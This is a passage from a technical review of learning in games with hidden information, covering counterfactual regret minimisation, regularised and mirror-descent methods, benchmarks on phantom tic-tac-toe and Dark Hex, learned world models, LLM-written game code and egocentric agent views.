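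Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing evenly between their actions, and Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 2 has the queen in two of the six possible deals, one against the king and one against the jack, and Player 1 bets half the time in each, so the weight is 2 · (1/6) · (1/2) = 1/6. Calling earns 0 on average, folding earns −1, and the current even policy earns −½. The regret is therefore 1/6 · ½ = 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so Player 2 always calls in the second round. Player 1's bluffs with the jack did better than checking in the first round, so Player 1 always bluffs with it in the second and loses two dollars each time. The policies keep swinging back and forth while their averages settle.

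Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total average regret is at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the pair of average policies. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets, two actions at each, and payoffs from −2 to +2, so the bound is about 34/√T. To guarantee an average regret of a cent takes about 11.5 million rounds, and halving that takes four times as many.

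In practice CFR converges much faster than the bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a sampled version on a simplified form of two-player limit hold'em with 1.65 trillion states. After two billion rounds, which took just under 14 days on four processors, a worst-case opponent inside the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a later variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/T in experiments, and researchers used it to essentially solve the full game.

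The guarantee covers only the average policy. A program has to store this average separately, weighting each round's policy at an information set by how likely the player's own earlier actions were to lead there. That is easy with a table but hard with a neural network, since averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Basic CFR also works through the whole game tree, so it needs the rules.

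Some recent work tries to make the last policy converge without a penalty. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) analysed a modified rule for turning regrets into probabilities, based on a change other researchers introduced in 2025. Under this rule, the step size shrinks as the total size of the regrets grows, so each new round matters less. Li and Huang proved that the total settles at a finite value, and that the last policy converges at a steady exponential rate if the resulting step size is small enough and every action the equilibrium leaves out is strictly worse. They tested 240 random games, of which 163 had a unique equilibrium with random play, and all 163 met the step-size condition. The proofs cover only two-player zero-sum games in which each player makes one simultaneous choice, so they do not yet extend to poker's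 sequences of bets.

### Penalties that make the last policy converge

In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied a broad family of learning rules called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player keeps a running total of how well each action has done and plays a smoothed version of the best one. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started if the equilibrium gives every action some probability. The proof assumes continuous time, as does the perfect circle in matching pennies. The regulariser only smooths the choice of action and does not stop the cycling.

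Perolat and colleagues then changed the reward. Each player loses reward for choosing an action more often than a fixed *reference policy* does, and the opponent gains the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. The policies now converge exponentially fast, but to the equilibrium of the altered game.

One of their examples is a lopsided version of matching pennies in which Player 1 wins 1 if both players choose the first action, wins 10 if both choose the second, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose the first action with probability 11/13, about 0.846. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reference policy that chooses both actions equally often, learning settles at probabilities of 0.675 for Player 1 and 0.902 for Player 2. This lowers Player 1's guaranteed average payoff from 0.69 to 0.35.

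To get back to the original equilibrium, they make the policies just reached the new reference and repeat. Working this out for the lopsided game gives:

| Round | Player 1, first action | Player 2, first action | Divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
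| Equilibrium | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 | 0 |

The divergence is the sum over the two players of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It falls every round, as the theory requires. Exploitability doesn't fall every round, because a small excess of first actions lets the opponent avoid the large payment more often. Someone who checked only exploitability might think training had gone wrong in the third round.

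Perolat and colleagues proved that the repeated procedure converges when every equilibrium gives every action some probability, and conjectured that it also converges in other cases. The proof doesn't cover Kuhn poker, because a player holding the king never folds to a bet in equilibrium. In experiments with neural networks, they gradually weakened the penalty to reduce exploitability in Leduc poker, a small two-round game, to 0.05, compared with 0.06 for an earlier method. Learning could diverge when the penalty became too weak.

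### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty into the policy update instead of the reward. At each information set, *magnetic mirror descent* chooses the next policy as

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximises E[qₜ(A)] − α · KL(π, μ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

- E[qₜ(A)] is the expected value of an action A drawn from π, given the players' current policies. This term moves the policy towards actions that earn more.
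- α · KL(π, μ) penalises distance from a reference policy μ, called the *magnet*. It damps the cycle. With an even magnet it works as an entropy penalty.
- (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ) penalises distance from the current policy, so that no single update is too large.

The maximum has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · μ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·qₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

With two actions and a magnet that gives both equal probability, the player can compute the update using the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The player adds η times the difference in value between the actions, then divides by 1 + αη. Suppose that in ordinary matching pennies Player 1 plays heads with probability 0.80, Player 2 plays heads with probability 0.60, and α = η = 0.2. Heads is worth 0.4 more than tails to Player 1, so Player 1's log-odds go from 1.386 to (1.386 + 0.08)/1.04 = 1.410, and the probability of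 heads rises to 0.804. Without the magnet it would rise to 0.812.

The policies converge to a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics in which players choose better actions more often but still make some mistakes. Sokota and colleagues proved that each update divides a bound on the divergence by 1 + ηα if η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's policy affects the other's payoffs. If L is 1, the bound halves about every 70 updates when α = η = 0.1, and about every 6,900 when both are 0.01. A weaker penalty brings the players closer to a Nash equilibrium but makes convergence much slower.

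For games with several decisions, the proof requires policies written in a form that covers whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning usually updates each decision separately, and Sokota and colleagues had no proof for that version. They tested it on four small games, including Kuhn poker, while either weakening the penalty over time or letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. The last policy approached a Nash equilibrium about as fast as CFR's average policy, or faster, though CFR+ did best.

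*NashDreamer* (2026) notes that a fixed magnet leaves some exploitability however long training lasts. Its authors say they know of no convergence results for a changing magnet, but Yu, Liu and colleagues had proved one in *NashPG* (2025), for an idealised version in which each round runs to completion before the magnet moves. If the method measures distance by KL divergence, their proof needs an equilibrium that gives every plan some probability, much as Perolat and colleagues' does. They give no guarantee for the practical version, which trains a neural network on sampled games.

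Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, already tend to include an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that ordinary policy-gradient methods, with good settings, should work about as well as methods designed for games, and they tested this in more than 7,000 training runs.

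### Games with more players or mixed interests

The results so far depend heavily on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Beyond that setting, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no *uncoupled* learning rule of a broad kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if the way a player adjusts its policy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time that respond to everyone's current policies. Rules with memory and random experimentation can avoid this limitation, but they may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium.

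Most reinforcement learning agents are uncoupled, because each sees only its own reward. Complete rules in the code don't help a learner that never receives the others' payoffs. This isn't a problem in two-player zero-sum games, because a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's.

Agents that keep their regret low still reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. It may require coordination that independent players couldn't arrange. A *correlated equilibrium* is stricter because a player must also have no reason to switch after learning which action the distribution has picked for it. Garrido-Merchán observes that people often claim that low-regret self-play reaches the stricter kind.

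A version of rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. A win pays a dollar, a loss costs a dollar and a tie costs both players 50 cents. If the players' joint choices are spread evenly over the six outcomes without a tie, each player averages zero. A player who always chose the same action instead would meet each of the opponent's actions a third of the time and lose about 17 cents on average because of the ties, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who knows that their assigned action this round is rock also knows that the opponent has paper or scissors. Switching to scissors would then earn ½ · 1 + ½ · (−½) = ¼ dollar on average, compared with zero for rock. In two-player zero-sum games, separating a coarse correlated equilibrium into each player's own average policy always gives a Nash equilibrium, which is why CFR works there, but it may not with more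 players or mixed interests.

Even if learning settles, the game may have several equilibria. In a stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone earns 0, and a player who hunts a hare always earns 3. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. If the players start by choosing each option half the time, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting a hare earns 3, so both learn to hunt hares and earn 3 each instead of 4. Garrido-Merchán describes a general tendency of noisy independent learners to favour the equilibrium that is safer when the other player is unpredictable. Teams with a single shared reward can also have several equally good joint plans and fail to agree on one. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether separate runs of a simulated economy learn similar tax policies.

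### Convergence when the state is hidden

For games with hidden state that are not two-player zero-sum, researchers have proved convergence only by adding assumptions. Some assume that the observations contain enough information about the state for agents to learn how the game works. Others assume that older observations soon stop mattering, or that agents share part of what they see.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) took the first approach. Their *weakly revealing* condition roughly requires different probabilities over the hidden states to produce measurably different probabilities over the agents' joint observations. An observation that is red 60% of the time in one state and 40% in another meets the condition, because agents can tell the two states apart through repeated play. They could not if it were red half the time in both. Under this condition, the number of games the agents need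 to play grows only polynomially. But Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that the method relies on a separate procedure to compute equilibria, which may be intractable.

Even when a condition holds for the agents' joint observations, each agent sees only its own part of them. Agents that see different things can form conflicting beliefs, so assumptions that make learning manageable for one agent may not be enough for several. Liu and Zhang (2023) addressed this by letting agents share information. For cooperative games with sufficiently informative observations, they obtained a *quasi-polynomial* running time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. According to Jordan and Kamgarpour, the running time still grows exponentially with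 the number of agents.

Jordan and Kamgarpour require no communication between agents, but they cover a narrower class of games. Each agent observes only its own state, which only its own actions affect. Agents affect one another only through their rewards. The game must also be a *potential game*, meaning that there is a single function of the state and everyone's actions such that, when one agent alone changes what it does, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Teams with a shared reward are the simplest example. When agents improve their own rewards one at a time, each improvement also increases this function.

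Each agent bases its actions on only its last m observations and the actions between them. This is justified by *filter stability*: if two different beliefs about the state both take in the same new action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by at least a fraction ρ. For a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an exact equilibrium of the version with short memories is then an equilibrium of the real game to within

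8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

In a 20-step game with two actions and two observations, ρ = 0.9 and m = 6 give an error of 0.03, out of a possible total reward of 20. An agent has to learn what to do after each of 2,048 six-observation histories. If ρ is 0.5, the error is still 0.2 with m = 15, and the number of histories rises to 537 million.

In the algorithm, the agents play a batch of games with fixed policies. Each agent then estimates from its own records what tends to follow each short history, works backwards to find the best actions, and moves its policy part of the way towards them. Moving only part of the way prevents the agents from all switching at once and cycling. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, at least one of the policies reached along the way is close to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the last. The algorithm's complexity is quasi-polynomial and doesn't grow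 exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem assumes that every observation is possible in every state, and that the histories a best reply would lead to come up often enough in training.

The theorem does not fit poker, because filter stability requires a state that changes quickly and observations that are fairly noisy. A card stays the same for the whole hand, so an old bet can remain informative until the showdown. The theorem is better suited to applications such as radio devices sharing a channel, since their conditions keep changing and they mainly affect one another through interference.

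Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, also study potential games, but let agents share part of their observations and don't require separate hidden states. Each agent compresses the shared history and its own memory into a fixed number of internal states. The average gain any agent could get by changing its policy is then at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T over T updates, plus an error that more training doesn't remove. That error depends on how much the compression distorts the belief an agent would form from the full shared history. When the distortion is small, the error grows roughly with its square root, so halving the error requires cutting the distortion to about a quarter.

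The proof assumes that agents know exactly how much better each action is than their average, which in practice they would have to estimate. Yang and Doan also ran simulations with neural networks and a related algorithm. In one, two devices shared a channel that could carry only one message at a time. Agents that remembered the last two steps learned to take turns well enough to improve their reward, while agents that used only the current observation failed to learn.

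### Critics that see the full state

In *actor-critic* learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that estimates future reward. A centralised critic receives the full state during training, and often every agent's action, while each actor receives only its own agent's observations.

Giving the critic the full state makes its target easier to learn. In matching pennies, the value of heads to Player 1 keeps changing as Player 2 learns. A critic given both coins only has to learn the fixed rule that matching coins earn Player 1 a dollar and different coins lose one. In longer games, the critic's target still shifts because later rewards depend on changing policies, but the critic no longer has to infer the hidden state. In Kuhn poker, for example, it can attribute a losing call with the queen to the opponent having been dealt the king.

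However, a critic given only the state can mislead the actor, as Baisero and Amato showed in 2022. If the policy depends on what the agent remembers, the state alone doesn't determine how much reward will follow. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and an agent can look before choosing, which reduces its reward by 0.1. An agent that looks always finds the prize, while one that doesn't finds it half the time. If the agent currently looks in half of its games, a critic given only the prize's location learns an average value of 0.75, whether or not the agent has looked. Looking then appears to reduce the reward by 0.1 and bring no benefit, so an actor trained on these estimates would learn not to look, even though looking raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

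They correct this by giving the critic both the state and the agent's history. The critic can then learn that a prize on the left is worth 1 when the agent has seen it there and ½ when the agent hasn't looked. These values, averaged over the states possible given the agent's history, equal the true value of that history, so the critic no longer biases the actor. The bias arises when the critic's estimates replace later rewards in training. A state-only critic does not bias the average update if training uses the rewards the agent actually received and subtracts the critic's estimate only to reduce noise.

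A perfect critic would not stop the cycling, because the players in matching pennies cycled even when their gradient updates used the exact value of each action.

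## Controlled tests: hiding the moves and withholding the rules

Tic-tac-toe is a draw when both players play well, because each can see the other's threats and block them. Phantom tic-tac-toe has the same winning lines, but neither player sees the other's marks, and the first player has a large advantage. Rudolph and colleagues calculated that the first player averages 0.667 in equilibrium, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This is probably because the first player is usually a mark ahead and the second player has to guess where to block.

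### The cost of a failed move

A game with hidden moves needs a rule for players who choose a square that the opponent already holds. Under the *classical* rules they choose again, so a failed attempt reveals one of the opponent's marks without using up the turn. Under the *abrupt* rules they lose the turn, and the first player's average in phantom tic-tac-toe drops to 0.550.

The same rule matters much more in Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. The first player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the second tries to connect left to right. A full board always contains a winning connection, so there are no draws. On a 3×3 board, the first player can always win when both players see all the stones, and also in *Dark Hex*, where players don't see each other's stones, under the classical rules. Under the abrupt rules, the first player's average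 score is 0.384, equivalent to winning about 69% of games.

| Game | First player's average | States | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, classical | 0.667 | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.550 | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| 3×3 Dark Hex, classical | 1.000 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| 3×3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 0.384 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |

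Ordinary tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions. The numbers in the table are much larger because a state here includes the order of all moves and failed attempts so far, which affects what each player knows.

Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy for the first player in classical Dark Hex that never loses. In each situation, it gives the player a short list of cells to try in order. The list is one cell longer than the number of opposing stones the player hasn't located, so at least one cell on it must be free. To check the strategy, they calculated its average result against an opponent who moves at random. Such an opponent could play any possible sequence of moves, so an average of exactly 1 means that no opponent can beat the strategy. They also argue that on every board the player considers possible, each cell on the list must be either occupied or a winning move. A player who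 could see all the stones would therefore do no better.

The abrupt rule would change nothing if players could see the board, because they would have no need to try an occupied cell and would never gain by giving up a turn. It matters only when moves are hidden, since a player who tries a cell with a hidden piece loses the turn. The rule can also leave players unsure how many pieces the opponent has. Under the classical rules they always know, because every turn ends with a new piece on the board, but under the abrupt rules the opponent's last turn may have failed. The effect of hiding the moves therefore depends on how easily players can recover the information they can't see.

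### Seven learning algorithms on five games

These games are small enough for a program to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly, in 30 to 90 seconds, but large enough to be a serious test for neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues used the four games in the table and a version of Liar's Dice, in which two players each roll two five-sided dice in secret and take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. They compared seven algorithms:

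- PPO and PPG, two policy-gradient methods designed for general use, and magnetic mirror descent, which closely resembles them.
- R-NaD, a neural-network version of Perolat and colleagues' method of penalising distance from a reference policy.
- NFSP, a neural-network version of fictitious play.
- PSRO, which keeps a growing collection of policies. It repeatedly finds an equilibrium among them, trains a best reply to that mixture and adds the reply to the collection.
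- ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to neural networks.

In the tuning round, they tried 50 combinations of settings for every pairing of game and algorithm and trained each combination three times, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then trained the five best combinations for each pairing ten more times from new random starting points, adding 1,750 runs. These new runs were necessary because the best of 50 combinations may have done well partly by luck. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment took more than 345,000 processor hours.

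The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and no other algorithm outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER did poorly throughout. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex but did badly in the other board games. In each of the four board games, at least half of PSRO's settings gave an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher, which means a worst-case opponent would win nearly every game. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

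The weight of the entropy bonus, which rewards random play, had a large effect. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. This difference may explain why PPO did badly in earlier studies of such games. The result also fits the theory that learning can cycle when the bonus is too small.

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each competing family, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The competing algorithms might also need settings far outside the searched range. The comparison was also uneven because the search for policy-gradient settings started from an entropy weight that had already worked in games of this kind, while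 most other settings started from software defaults. They did widen the range for the number of games PSRO uses to train each reply, but PSRO did no better.

All seven algorithms learned from sampled play. For comparison, Rudolph and colleagues ran methods that use the exact rules and store a policy entry for every information set. After 512 passes through the game, a version of CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex. For magnetic mirror descent, they estimated exploitability at about 0.14 and 0.20 after 10 million steps. A program that can use the full rules therefore gets far closer to an equilibrium in these games, but storing every information set becomes impossible in larger ones.

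### Search with and without the rules

The best-known test of withholding the rules comes from games in which players see the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by self-play. It chose its moves using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on moves that have done well so far. AlphaZero used the exact rules to work out each resulting position. MuZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2020, replaced those rules with a learned model and matched AlphaZero in all three games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this model only had to predict what was useful for choosing moves, not what the board would look like. MuZero still learned from games that a simulator ran under the true rules.

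Hidden moves cause trouble for this kind of search even when the program has the exact rules. A simple approach is to guess several possible states, search each one as if it were visible, and average the results. This can produce an error called *strategy fusion*. In the earlier example, a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and looking first reduces the payoff by 0.1. The prize's location is visible in each guessed state, so the search values choosing without looking at 1 and looking first at 0.9. Averaging doesn't change these values, so the program chooses without looking and finds the prize only half the time. The value of 1 would be correct only if the program could open a different door in each guessed state, but a player who can't tell the states apart has to open the same door in both.

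In *MAPLE*, Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) reduced this error by having all the guessed states share one search tree, so that the program considers the same sequence of moves in each state. They tested it in 9×9 Phantom Go, where players see only their own stones and any captures, and in 11×11 Dark Hex. Against the same set of opponents, MAPLE won 88% of its Phantom Go games and 82% of its Dark Hex games, while an earlier extension of AlphaZero that searched the guessed states separately won 59% and 68%. Both programs had the exact rules, so the improvement came from how they handled the hidden stones.

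### Learning the rules while moves are hidden

A program that lacks the rules and can't see its opponent's moves has a harder problem, because it may mistake the opponent's habits for rules. As in matching pennies, what it learns stops being true when the opponent changes policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that sees both players' choices needs nine observations, one for each pair of choices, to learn all the payoffs permanently.

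The study that introduced *NashDreamer*, a method that trains a policy partly on games generated by a learned model, tested this problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the payoffs doubled whenever someone played paper. A model given both players' choices during training learned the payoffs perfectly. One given only a single player's choices had a larger error after training than before. NashDreamer therefore gives its model both players' actions and observations during training, while each policy still uses only what its own player sees.

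In phantom tic-tac-toe, this approach needed about a quarter as many real games as R-NaD alone to reach the same exploitability. It did worse than R-NaD alone in Leduc poker, where its model failed to separate the possible deals. Even after the researchers adjusted the settings, the model sometimes dealt both players the same card, which the real deck doesn't allow. The benefit of a learned model therefore depended on the game, even when training revealed everything the players had seen.

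Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, applied MuZero's idea to games with hidden moves but no dice or shuffled cards. Their program, LAMIR, also learns from both players' views. Because there may be too many information sets to search, it learns to sort them into a limited number of groups and to predict what happens to each group after a move. During play, it runs a version of CFR on the groups.

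LAMIR was tested in a form of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes without seeing each other's bids and learn only who won each one. In a five-card version, LAMIR with enough groups was less exploitable than an R-NaD policy trained alongside it, but still somewhat exploitable, mainly because its model mispredicted rewards. In larger versions, it won between 54% and 80% of games against R-NaD, depending on the number of cards and how it formed the groups. These results show the benefit of searching with a learned model over not searching at all, but not how much LAMIR lost by not having the exact rules. An ordinary search of this kind with those rules would be too large to run.

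MuZero's original design has no special way to represent hidden cards. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained it on Skyjo, a card game in which many cards start face down, and compared it with a version that also had to predict who would win and where each player would finish. The second version did worse early in training but later won up to 75% of games against the original. The extra predictions may have helped the network retain clues about the hidden cards, though Haile didn't directly check what the network had stored.

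### Turning written rules into a program

A program can also have the rules in words but lack code that carries them out. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, a description of a game and records of five matches played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program for the game, with functions that list the legal moves, update the state and work out what each player sees. The researchers tested this code against the recorded matches and sent any errors back for correction, up to 500 times. An ordinary search program then used the finished code to choose moves.

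For games with hidden information, the language model also had to write a function that guesses the hidden state. It takes one player's observations and actions and produces a complete history that could have led to them, including the opponent's moves and any cards dealt. The researchers could check a guess by replaying it in the generated program to see whether it reproduced the player's observations. This check shows whether a history is possible but not how likely it is, because the likelihood also depends on the opponent's policy.

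Lehrach and colleagues used two kinds of training records. In *open-deck* training, the records include the hidden states and everyone's actions, as if the players had shown their cards after each game. In *closed-deck* training, they contain only what one player saw and did. In both cases, players see only their own observations during real play. With closed-deck records, the researchers can't directly test whether the program updates the hidden state correctly. They can check only that the guessed histories reproduce the player's observations and that the program can play random games without crashing, so errors in the rules and errors in the guesses could cancel out.

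In the five games with full sight, the generated programs predicted at least 99.9% of test moves correctly. The cleanest comparison of play is with an opponent that used the same search and the game's true code. Play was fairly even in Connect Four and in an invented variant of chess. Every game of tic-tac-toe was a draw, and the generated program won 125 of 200 games in an invented larger version. It won only 15 of 200 games of backgammon in the detailed results, although Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won any of the five games.

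The other five games have hidden information. In Bargaining, players negotiate over items without knowing how much the others value them. The researchers invented Quadranto and Hand of War so that the language model could not have seen them before. The first three rows below give the generated program's average lead in points per game. The last two give its wins and losses in 200 games, and the rest were draws.

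| Game | Moves predicted correctly (open deck) | Valid hidden histories (open deck) | Against true code: open deck | Against true code: closed deck | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro: open deck | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro: closed deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | +2.4 | +0.9 | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | −115.6 | −116.9 | +121.8 | −17.2 |
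| Quadranto | 100% | 99% | 17–10 | 21–14 | 166–26 | 140–48 |
| Hand of War | 98% | 94% | 51–133 | 78–97 | 68–118 | 95–67 |

In Quadranto, the generated program performed about as well as the true code. It did better in Bargaining, but there it also had a generated function for judging unfinished games, which its opponent lacked. In Leduc, the results varied too much from game to game for the small differences to mean much.

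Gin rummy was a clear failure. Its scoring has several stages, and the code still contained errors after all 500 corrections. The generated program forfeited 94% of its open-deck games against the true code by making an illegal move or crashing. The program had a large lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves without a program in these matches, because Gemini forfeited almost every game. Forfeits also decided all 200 backgammon games against Gemini and 189 of 200 in the chess variant. The arena didn't tell players which moves were legal, so these matches tested whether Gemini could follow the rules as much as how well it played.

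In Hand of War, the open-deck program lost more often than it won even against an opponent choosing moves at random. The closed-deck program did better, although it had learned from less information. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that it was free to represent the game more simply. Part of the difference came from forfeits, which accounted for 50 of the open-deck program's 118 losses to Gemini and none of the closed-deck program's losses.

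Closed-deck training usually made the guessed histories less reliable. The share that fitted the player's observations in new games fell from 100% to 67% in Bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy. It stayed above 95% in Leduc poker and Quadranto. Knowing the written rules seems to make up for unseen states in simple games, but much less when the rules are hard to turn into code.

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller language model to write such programs in one attempt. They trained it on 23 games and tested it on seven others. Its overall score on automatic checks rose from 47% to 53%, compared with 67% for the larger GPT-4o. The hardest checks were those on guessing hidden histories. The small model passed only 5% of them after training, and GPT-4o passed 14%. In several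 programs, the small model commented that the function was too complicated and wrote a simplified substitute. Serapio and colleagues didn't test how well a search program could play using the code.

*PatchWorld* (2026) describes a related method for building programs from text records of observations and actions, without access to hidden states. The programs explicitly record what the agent believes about the hidden state, in a form a person can read and correct.

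### Larger boards

In small games, researchers can trace a difference in results to a single change in the rules or in what players see, and can measure exactly how far a policy is from an equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a 3×3 board for abrupt Dark Hex because it was the largest for which the researchers could calculate exact exploitability. That size may also be a special case. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the first player has no sure win without randomising in classical 4×4 Dark Hex, so hiding the stones may start to matter at that size.

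In larger games, researchers often train new opponents to exploit a finished policy. This can show that a policy has weaknesses, but a stronger opponent might find more. Direct matches can give a different result, because a policy can have fewer weaknesses without being better at exploiting a particular opponent. In 13-card Goofspiel, opponents trained against *NashDreamer* won 0.17 points, summed over the two seats, compared with 0.36 against R-NaD without a learned model. Yet NashDreamer did no better than R-NaD when the two played each other.

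Very small games can also reward a skill that matters less in large ones. Leduc poker has 936 information sets, so a learning agent meets each one many times and can refine its probabilities there. In a large game, most situations are new, and the agent has to apply what it learned elsewhere. The phantom and dark games, with millions of information sets, partly test this ability. But all five of Rudolph and colleagues' games are two-player and zero-sum, so their results may not carry over to games with more players or mixed interests.

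## Training experiments: what agents learn from a limited view of their surroundings

The rules of a card game determine what each player can see, but the designer of a simulated world with a map has to decide how much of the map to show each agent. A common choice is an *egocentric view*, a window centred on the agent that moves with it.

### How to build an egocentric view

On a map of square cells, a window of radius r contains every cell within r rows and r columns of the agent, so a radius of 2 gives a 5×5 window. Some designers also require a clear line of sight. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) combines the two conditions in one formula for the set of cells an agent sees:

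V = { x : ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ φ and vis(x) = 1 }

Here c is the agent's cell, φ is the radius, and ‖x − c‖∞ is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances from c to cell x. vis(x) is 1 if nothing blocks the agent's view of x. In that simulation, φ shrinks when the agent stands in smoke.

When an agent is near the edge of the map, part of its window extends past the edge, and the program fills that part with padding such as black pixels. The agent can use this padding to infer its position. For example, if an agent with a 5×5 window sees two columns of padding on its left, it must be at the left edge.

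Switching from a fixed overhead map to an egocentric view hides everything outside the agent's window and gives the positions of visible objects relative to the agent. Researchers can separate these two effects by using an agent-centred window large enough to show the whole map from any position, such as a 17×17 window in a 9×9 room. Many comparisons don't do this. For example, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) replaces a 7×7 egocentric view with a fixed map of the whole grid, and acknowledges that this changes both visibility and coordinates.

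### The same pattern anywhere on the map

On a fixed map of a 9×9 room, there are 72 places where a key can be in the cell just to the agent's right, and a network that has learned to pick up the key in some of them may fail in the others. In a window centred on the agent, that key always appears at the same point of the input, so the network only has to learn the response once. Some programs also rotate the view so that the agent always faces up, and must then rotate the chosen action back before carrying it out.

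Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested the effect of the frame on a single agent that followed written instructions. In training, the agent learned to pick up ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven there. Hill and colleagues trained five agents with each view:

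| View | How much of the room is visible | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 9×9 | All | 40% |
| Centred, 5×5 | Part | 60% |
| Centred, twice the room's size | All | 64% |

The small window made the training task harder to learn but improved the test result. Agents with a centred view of the whole room did about as well, so the improvement came from centring the view, not from seeing less. The experiment used only five agents per view, so it could have missed a small effect of seeing less.

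Seeing less did seem to help in an experiment with arcade games. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained single agents on five levels of a game and tested them on 45 or 50 new ones. In Zelda, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. In Solarfox, a ship that never stops must collect diamonds without hitting bullets or the border. The table gives the share of new levels won.

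| View | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map, fixed | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Whole map, centred | 1.0% | 86.1% |
| Whole map, centred and rotated | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Cropped and centred | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Cropped, centred and rotated | 22.0% | 86.4% |

Centring accounts for most of the gain in Solarfox. In Zelda it had almost no effect until the researchers also cropped the view. They suggest that the agents had overfitted to the five training levels, and that a small patch of map is more likely than a whole map to reappear in a new level. Cropping may also have helped by making objects larger, since the network's input had a fixed size. In a third game, Boulderdash, agents won no more than 1% of the time on new levels with any view, possibly because they couldn't see how many diamonds they had collected.

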